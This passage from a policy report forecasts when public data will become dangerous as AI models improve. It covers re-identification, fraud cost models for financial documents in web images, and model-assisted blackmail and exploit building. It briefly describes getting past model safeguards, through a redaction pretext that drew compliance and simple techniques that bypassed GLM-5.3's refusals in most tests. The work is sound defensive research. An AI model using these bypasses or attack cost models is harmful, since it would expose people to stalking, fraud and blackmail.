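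### Measuring uplift over a web search

Researchers usually measure uplift in dangerous fields by comparing people who have only the internet with people who also have a model. In a study described in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. That would raise a success rate of 10% to about 34%, or one of 50% to about 82%.

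Someone with a written protocol for making a virus still has to carry it out in a laboratory. CSIS also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on how many completed the multistage work. Materials and manual skill were still the bottleneck. Most of the personal harms require no laboratory work. Once a stalker has an address or a blackmailer has proof of an affair, the hardest part may be over, so success on an information task is better evidence of real danger for these harms than it is in biology.

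The newest tests estimate how much labour a model saves. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November system card on expert teams that used Mythos 5.2 for difficult scientific projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for results produced with Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross Anthropic's next threshold for biology, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what number would have crossed it.

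The choice of baseline can determine whether a model's added ability looks significant. If developers compare each model with the one before, five successive gains of 50% may all look modest, but together they multiply ability by 7.6. Anthropic's policy avoids this for novel weapons by suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A fixed baseline shows the total gain, but it is less useful for measuring what a new release adds to models that criminals can already download.

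Search engines now show AI-written answers, so a group with "the internet alone" may be using a model unless the researchers prevent it. Evidence that a model adds little also goes out of date quickly. The laboratory trial tested models that are now more than a year old, so a developer can't learn much from it about Mythos 5.2.

### Catastrophes or many smaller harms

The best reason for the narrow scope is that some harms can't be undone. A laboratory that misjudges a biological weapon may contribute to thousands of deaths, and few people are qualified to run the tests. Laws already punish blackmail and stalking, wherever the information came from, and newer ones ban sexual fakes made from innocent photographs.

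A narrow rule is also easier to apply. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help make a nerve agent, though developers can disagree about whether a particular model would. But research into a named person is often legitimate, and developers held responsible for every harmful use of a public fact would probably block many honest users. A duty to prevent misuse of public facts could also easily conflict with free speech. California's privacy law exempts truthful, lawfully obtained information about matters of public concern.

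But SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, which leaves out harms that are just as large in total. If criminals used models to take $2,000 each from 500,000 people, the victims would lose $1 billion, the amount in the law's definition. The police would see 500,000 small crimes and would never solve many of them. Punishing offenders afterwards works worst when a model has enabled many new people to commit crimes.

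Gaps in the laboratories' frameworks can also become gaps in the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Regulation can also lead developers to test for risks that their own frameworks omit. Harmful manipulation is not among the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy, but the EU Code requires developers to assess it, and the Mythos 5.1 card includes a threshold and a test for it. Anthropic published the result but called it inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

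The arguments for a narrow scope mostly count against blocking users or delaying a release because of smaller harms, and are much weaker against measuring those harms. Without refusing any requests, a laboratory could report how well each new model researches consenting volunteers. At Paleka and colleagues' larger budget, asking a new model their 88 questions about seven people would cost about $490, plus the time needed to check the answers.

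## Forecasting which public data becomes hazardous next

Repeating those questions with each new model would show how exposed people already are. Those who hold public data need warning before then, because it takes time to restrict a database or to persuade thousands of schools to change their websites.

Parts of such a forecast already exist for software. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe an experiment by the research group Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but had not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, and a user only had to load the attacker's web page to lose files and saved passwords. The AI laboratories' safety frameworks set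 no thresholds for re-identification or image abuse, so similar forecasting work on forum posts or photographs would be mostly voluntary.

### A seven-step procedure

The procedure below joins practices that researchers already use separately. It is a proposal assembled here, not an established method.

1. List the kinds of public data, with who holds each, how many people it covers and whether others have copies.
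2. For each kind, write down every step from the data to a harm, including how the attacker would profit.
3. Estimate the cost, skill and chance of success for each step, as ranges.
4. Find the bottleneck step. If cost is the obstacle, set each step's cost to zero in turn and see which change does most to make the scheme pay. If skill is the obstacle, ask at which step most attackers would fail.
5. Test the strongest available model on that step.
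6. Extrapolate to the date when the scheme would start to pay.
7. Compare that date with the time needed to withdraw the data or protect people in some other way.

Puri (2026), of the research organisation RAND, did much of the second and third steps for past crimes and propaganda in *Small models, big threats*. Puri split each case into tasks, such as writing a post or cloning a voice, and estimated the computing power each task needs. Because details like the length of a fake voicemail were uncertain, Puri ran many simulations and gave ranges. Ten V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have met even the upper estimates for every campaign. The simulations did not test whether the campaigns would succeed, and Puri concedes that models small enough for such hardware may not yet be good enough for all the tasks.

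A laboratory that tests only the hardest step of an attack doesn't have to build the rest. But once models can do that step easily, another step becomes the hardest, and evaluators have to repeat the process from step 4.

The procedure would prevent more harm if data holders used it before publishing, while there are no copies to recall. Lermen and colleagues suggest that before releasing a dataset, researchers check whether agents could identify people in it.

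### Testing without creating victims

Consenting volunteers can confirm what a model finds, as they did for Paleka and colleagues. But they cannot consent for the relatives and former partners who turn up in the results, so researchers need to keep those results private. Researchers can also test models on their own data. One member of Carlini and colleagues' team had models analyse 540 of their own phone photographs from 2024. The models found relatives' names, dates of birth, addresses and jobs, and medical information on a scanned invoice. A test on one person's photographs shows that this is possible, but not how often it would work.

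Splitting accounts in two gives researchers thousands of known matches without naming anyone. Lermen and colleagues made two separate collections of split Reddit accounts. They used one to improve their attack and the other only for the final score, so that they couldn't tune the attack to the accounts they scored it on. The measured recall may still be too high, because the two halves of an account are so alike. A forecast should also be scored on data that wasn't used to develop it.

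Invented people are the safest test subjects, and they work well for testing whether a model can infer someone's age or job from a few posts. But they have no trail across the web for an agent to find, and Lermen and colleagues say it isn't clear how to build realistic synthetic data for re-identification. Wen and Li compromised by using artificial interviews about real people.

All these tests should use high reasoning effort. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, recall at 99% precision was 1.4% with low effort and 2.8% with high effort. A laboratory that tested only at low effort would have found half as many identifiable users. Low effort also saves less money each year as prices fall.

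Tests should also use a version of the model that does not refuse, because a refusal is weak evidence about ability. Carlini and colleagues asked a model to find social security numbers in scanned government files about the Kennedy assassination. It complied only after they told it that they were redacting private information, and it still refused 1,067 images. Counting these refusals as failures of skill would have underestimated what an attacker with another model could do. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Laboratories can measure their own safeguards separately from ability.

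### Three kinds of extrapolation

An evaluator can extrapolate from one model's results on increasingly large computing budgets. Because prices fall, what a model achieves today on a large budget is a rough forecast of what it will achieve later on a small one. Paleka and colleagues' agent correctly answered 55% of its questions for $16 and 78% for $70. Gains must eventually slow, because adding another 23 percentage points with the same proportional increase in budget, to about $306, would bring the agent to 101%. Two results aren't enough to estimate where the curve flattens. Some questions may be unanswerable on any budget because their answers aren't online.

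Extrapolating over model generations means giving the same test to successive models and extending the trend. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes how easy it is to underestimate the trend, because on many benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees recall rise from 2% to 4% in a year might expect 8% after two more years, when continued doubling would give 16%. Doubling must also stop before recall reaches 100%. If every model so far has scored zero, there is no trend to extend, though the next model may still succeed.

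The third method is to enlarge the pool of candidates. Lermen and colleagues drew a straight line through their results for pools of up to 89,000 people and extended it to 100 million, where it gives about 27% recall. That pool, more than 1,000 times larger than any they tested, would contain many more people with the same job, city and hobbies, and at some size even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell them apart. It might also include people who write much less than the active users in the test. The line is therefore more useful for showing that recall falls slowly as the pool grows than for predicting recall at 100 million.

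### Financial documents in public pictures

Some pictures on the open web show bank details or other financial information, but few people would look through a million pictures to find a dozen like these. Carlini and colleagues used Qwen-VL-72B, an open-weight model, to search a million random images from LAION, a public collection of five billion images from the web. The model flagged 210 images. The researchers checked these and found 12 that contained real, sensitive financial information.

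The next table sets out the steps to fraud. Only the model's cost and the numbers of images come from the experiment.

| Step | Cost per million images | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Download the images | $0 | Assumed to be negligible |
| Find likely documents with a model | $10,000 | Carlini and colleagues' estimate of $0.01 per image |
| Check 210 flagged images by hand | $84 | Assumed: one minute each, at $24 an hour |
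| Use 12 real documents for fraud | Already deducted from the gain | Assumed: an average gain of $20 per document, counting failures |

The attacker would spend $10,084 to gain $240. The main obstacle is the $10,000 cost of the search, not skill, since running an open-weight model on a folder of images takes only ordinary programming. The attacker would make $156 if the search were free, but would still lose almost $10,000 if only the checking were.

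Step 5 is to test the strongest model. Nobody looked through the 999,790 images that Qwen left unflagged, so the share of documents it finds is unknown. Researchers could photograph fake bank statements, mix them with ordinary pictures and count how many of the fakes each model finds. If Qwen missed half the documents in this test and the newest model missed none, an attacker using the newest model would find 24 documents per million images and gain $480.

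With 12 documents, the search must cost no more than $156 for the attacker to break even, which means that its price must fall 64-fold. With 24, it can cost $396, a 25-fold fall. Carlini and colleagues cite research showing that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 over three years, depending on the task. That is about 2.1-fold a year at the slow end and 9.7-fold at the fast end. Starting from May 2025, when they published their paper, the scheme would begin to pay on these dates:

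| Documents found per million | Necessary fall in price | Slow price decline | Fast price decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 64-fold | January 2031 | March 2027 |
| 24 | 25-fold | October 2029 | October 2026 |

The dates in the table are more than four years apart, but they may be close enough for a decision. Suppose that finding the images and getting their owners to remove them would take 18 months, and that the financial details stay usable for three years. Anyone who copies an image just before its removal can search it later, when searching is cheaper. As in Mosca's inequality for encryption, some people will be exposed if the attack becomes profitable within 4.5 years, the sum of the two periods. In December 2026, even the latest date is only about four years away, so the owners should already have started removing the images.

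The answer depends heavily on the assumed gain. If each document brought in only $2, 12 documents would bring in $24, less than the $84 cost of checking. Even with free search, the scheme would lose money, and checking would become the bottleneck.

Warning users may also be a better remedy than removing the images. A photo-sharing site could run the same search on its own pictures and tell users to delete any it finds and change their account details. Changing the details would make existing copies less useful. The search would cost the site about $833 per document at the 2025 price, but about $13 by the time attackers could break even.

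### A forecast from May 2025

Carlini and colleagues' whole paper can be read as a forecast made on a known date. They predicted that criminals who broke into many computers would stop treating every victim alike. Ordinary ransomware locks every victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. With a language model, malware could read each victim's messages and look at their photographs to find whatever that person would pay most to keep private.

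To test this, they used half a million emails of 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each employee's mail and found one who was having an affair with a colleague. No other model they tried could find it reliably. Processing all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars, or $20 per employee if the total were $3,000. In December 2026, Paleka and colleagues' cheaper agent cost $16 per person, even though it had to find its material on the web first. One of their longer dossiers also revealed an affair.

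The Enron emails stood in for files stolen from a computer, while the dossiers came from open sources. But in both cases a model has to infer what several harmless messages or posts reveal together, and that part of the forecast has proved largely accurate.

Carlini and colleagues also expected attackers to turn to programs with few users, which nobody had found worth searching. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The run cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the human work of checking the reports. Carlini and colleagues judged that still too expensive for criminals. The later scans of British government code cost about £32 per finding, but that figure includes minor flaws, so the two prices aren't directly comparable.

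Where they were wrong, they had underestimated the models. They wrote that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, and the ones they tried couldn't write working attacks on the Chrome extensions. Within a year, Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish. The Firefox attacks show that an open-weight model can now build them for a browser with 200 million users, at least when a published fix reveals where to look.

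They called their attacks too expensive "for now" but expected them to become profitable soon. It is harder to judge whether criminals have widely adopted these attacks, because the evidence above comes from researchers and defenders. The gang that blackmailed the British school did tailor its threat to one victim, but it needed a model that generates images rather than one that reads thousands of emails.

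### How much warning a laboratory can give

A laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its own model can add safeguards or delay the release. It can't do either for an open-weight model that another developer releases later. The time between the laboratory's discovery and use without safeguards is therefore roughly

*a* + *g*

where *a* is the time from the discovery to the laboratory's own release, and *g* is the time from then until an open-weight model has the same ability. If a laboratory finds the ability two months before release and open-weight models trail by three months, data holders have about five months. If the laboratory tests the model only on the day of release, they have three.

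Several groups have estimated *g*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the best open-weight model and finds the first day when a publicly available closed model had an equal score. The UK AI Security Institute estimates *g* for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI lists its other estimates in *Open-weight models*.

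| Source | Date | Ability | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning about furniture | About 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 |

Raschka's estimate of three months slightly overstates the warning time. The weights of the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared, but attackers had already been able to download Kimi for a month.

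The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and four to six months on public ones. A laboratory's unpublished test might therefore show a longer gap than the usual indexes, but it could also show none. In Wen and Li's test on artificial interviews, two of the five best configurations at identifying people used open-weight models, so the gap might give data holders no warning. It might also give none for the search for financial documents, because an open-weight model has already done it and only the price protects people. Laboratories would need to measure the gap for each bottleneck step.

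Even *a* + *g* is an upper limit only while the closed model's safeguards hold. Summarising posts or describing a picture looks like ordinary use, so attackers may be able to do it with the closed model as soon as it comes out. But attackers who want to run everything on a home computer may have to wait longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

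In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview for selected defenders only, which tested such a warning in practice. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues consider it similarly good at building complete attacks. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the Firefox tests support their basic claim. In about four months, defenders found many flaws, including more than 10,000 in important software by Fasano and colleagues' count. Repairs took more time than finding the flaws, and few of those in Anthropic's public ledger had a recorded fix by mid-November.

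A few months is enough time to close a single database but not to pass a law. NHS England gave its teams 12 days' notice to make their repositories private, while American agencies have until 2035 to finish replacing their encryption.

### Late forecasts and false alarms

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

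Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favourable picture of one-year forecasts. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. This error is worrying because hacking is closer than mathematics to the harms this report covers.

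Forecasting an ability is also different from forecasting what people will do with it. Todd notes that most forecasters underestimated the models but correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Harm may lag behind ability in the same way. AI systems could help produce the many forecasts needed, since Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. However, Step 6 requires harder, conditional forecasts, such as whether blackmail will rise if the next model can match twice as many accounts. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

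If forecasts tend to be late, data holders could act earlier, but false alarms restrict access to low-risk data. NIH kept its genetic summaries behind an application process for ten years before deciding the risk was low. Most of the NHS repositories that closed in 2026 probably also posed little danger.

Suppose closing a database costs researchers $1 million a year in lost work, and leaving it open would cause $10 million of harm a year once an attack becomes profitable. Closing it for a year is worthwhile if the chance of an attack becoming profitable that year is above 10%. If half the harm would happen anyway because attackers already have copies, the chance must be above 20%. Closing old data that many people have copied therefore requires a higher chance of attack than closing new data does.

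Holders could also use the earliest date at which data might plausibly become hazardous to decide when to take inexpensive, easily reversed steps, such as limiting bulk downloads or holding back new material. They could reserve full withdrawal for data whose middle estimate is no further away than the time withdrawal takes.

### Who should see the forecast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. One type is an attention hazard, which arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already available. A list of public data that will soon be dangerous fits this description closely. It would contain no secrets, but attackers could use it to choose which data to copy before the holders take it down.

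Carlini and colleagues published their attacks because they expected criminals to adopt them as soon as they became profitable, whether or not anyone had written about them. Lermen and colleagues argued that any moderately sophisticated attacker could already carry out their attack, and that users needed to know about it while it still took some effort. Both arguments are stronger for attacks that already work than for forecasts, because someone who learns today that a kind of data will be dangerous in 2029 has three years to collect it.

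When one organisation holds the data, a laboratory can warn it privately first, as Anthropic did with the designers of HAWK. Private warnings can fail. Carlini and colleagues wrote to the developers of every Chrome extension they had found flaws in, and only one replied and fixed the problem. Security researchers commonly set a deadline for publication, which gives the holder a reason to act.

Nobody can privately warn everyone who has posted a photograph or written on a forum, so a secret forecast about such data protects almost no one. Laboratories should publish the kind of data at risk, the estimated cost per target and the forecast range of dates. They can leave out the prompts and code, which would help attackers more than the people who posted the data.
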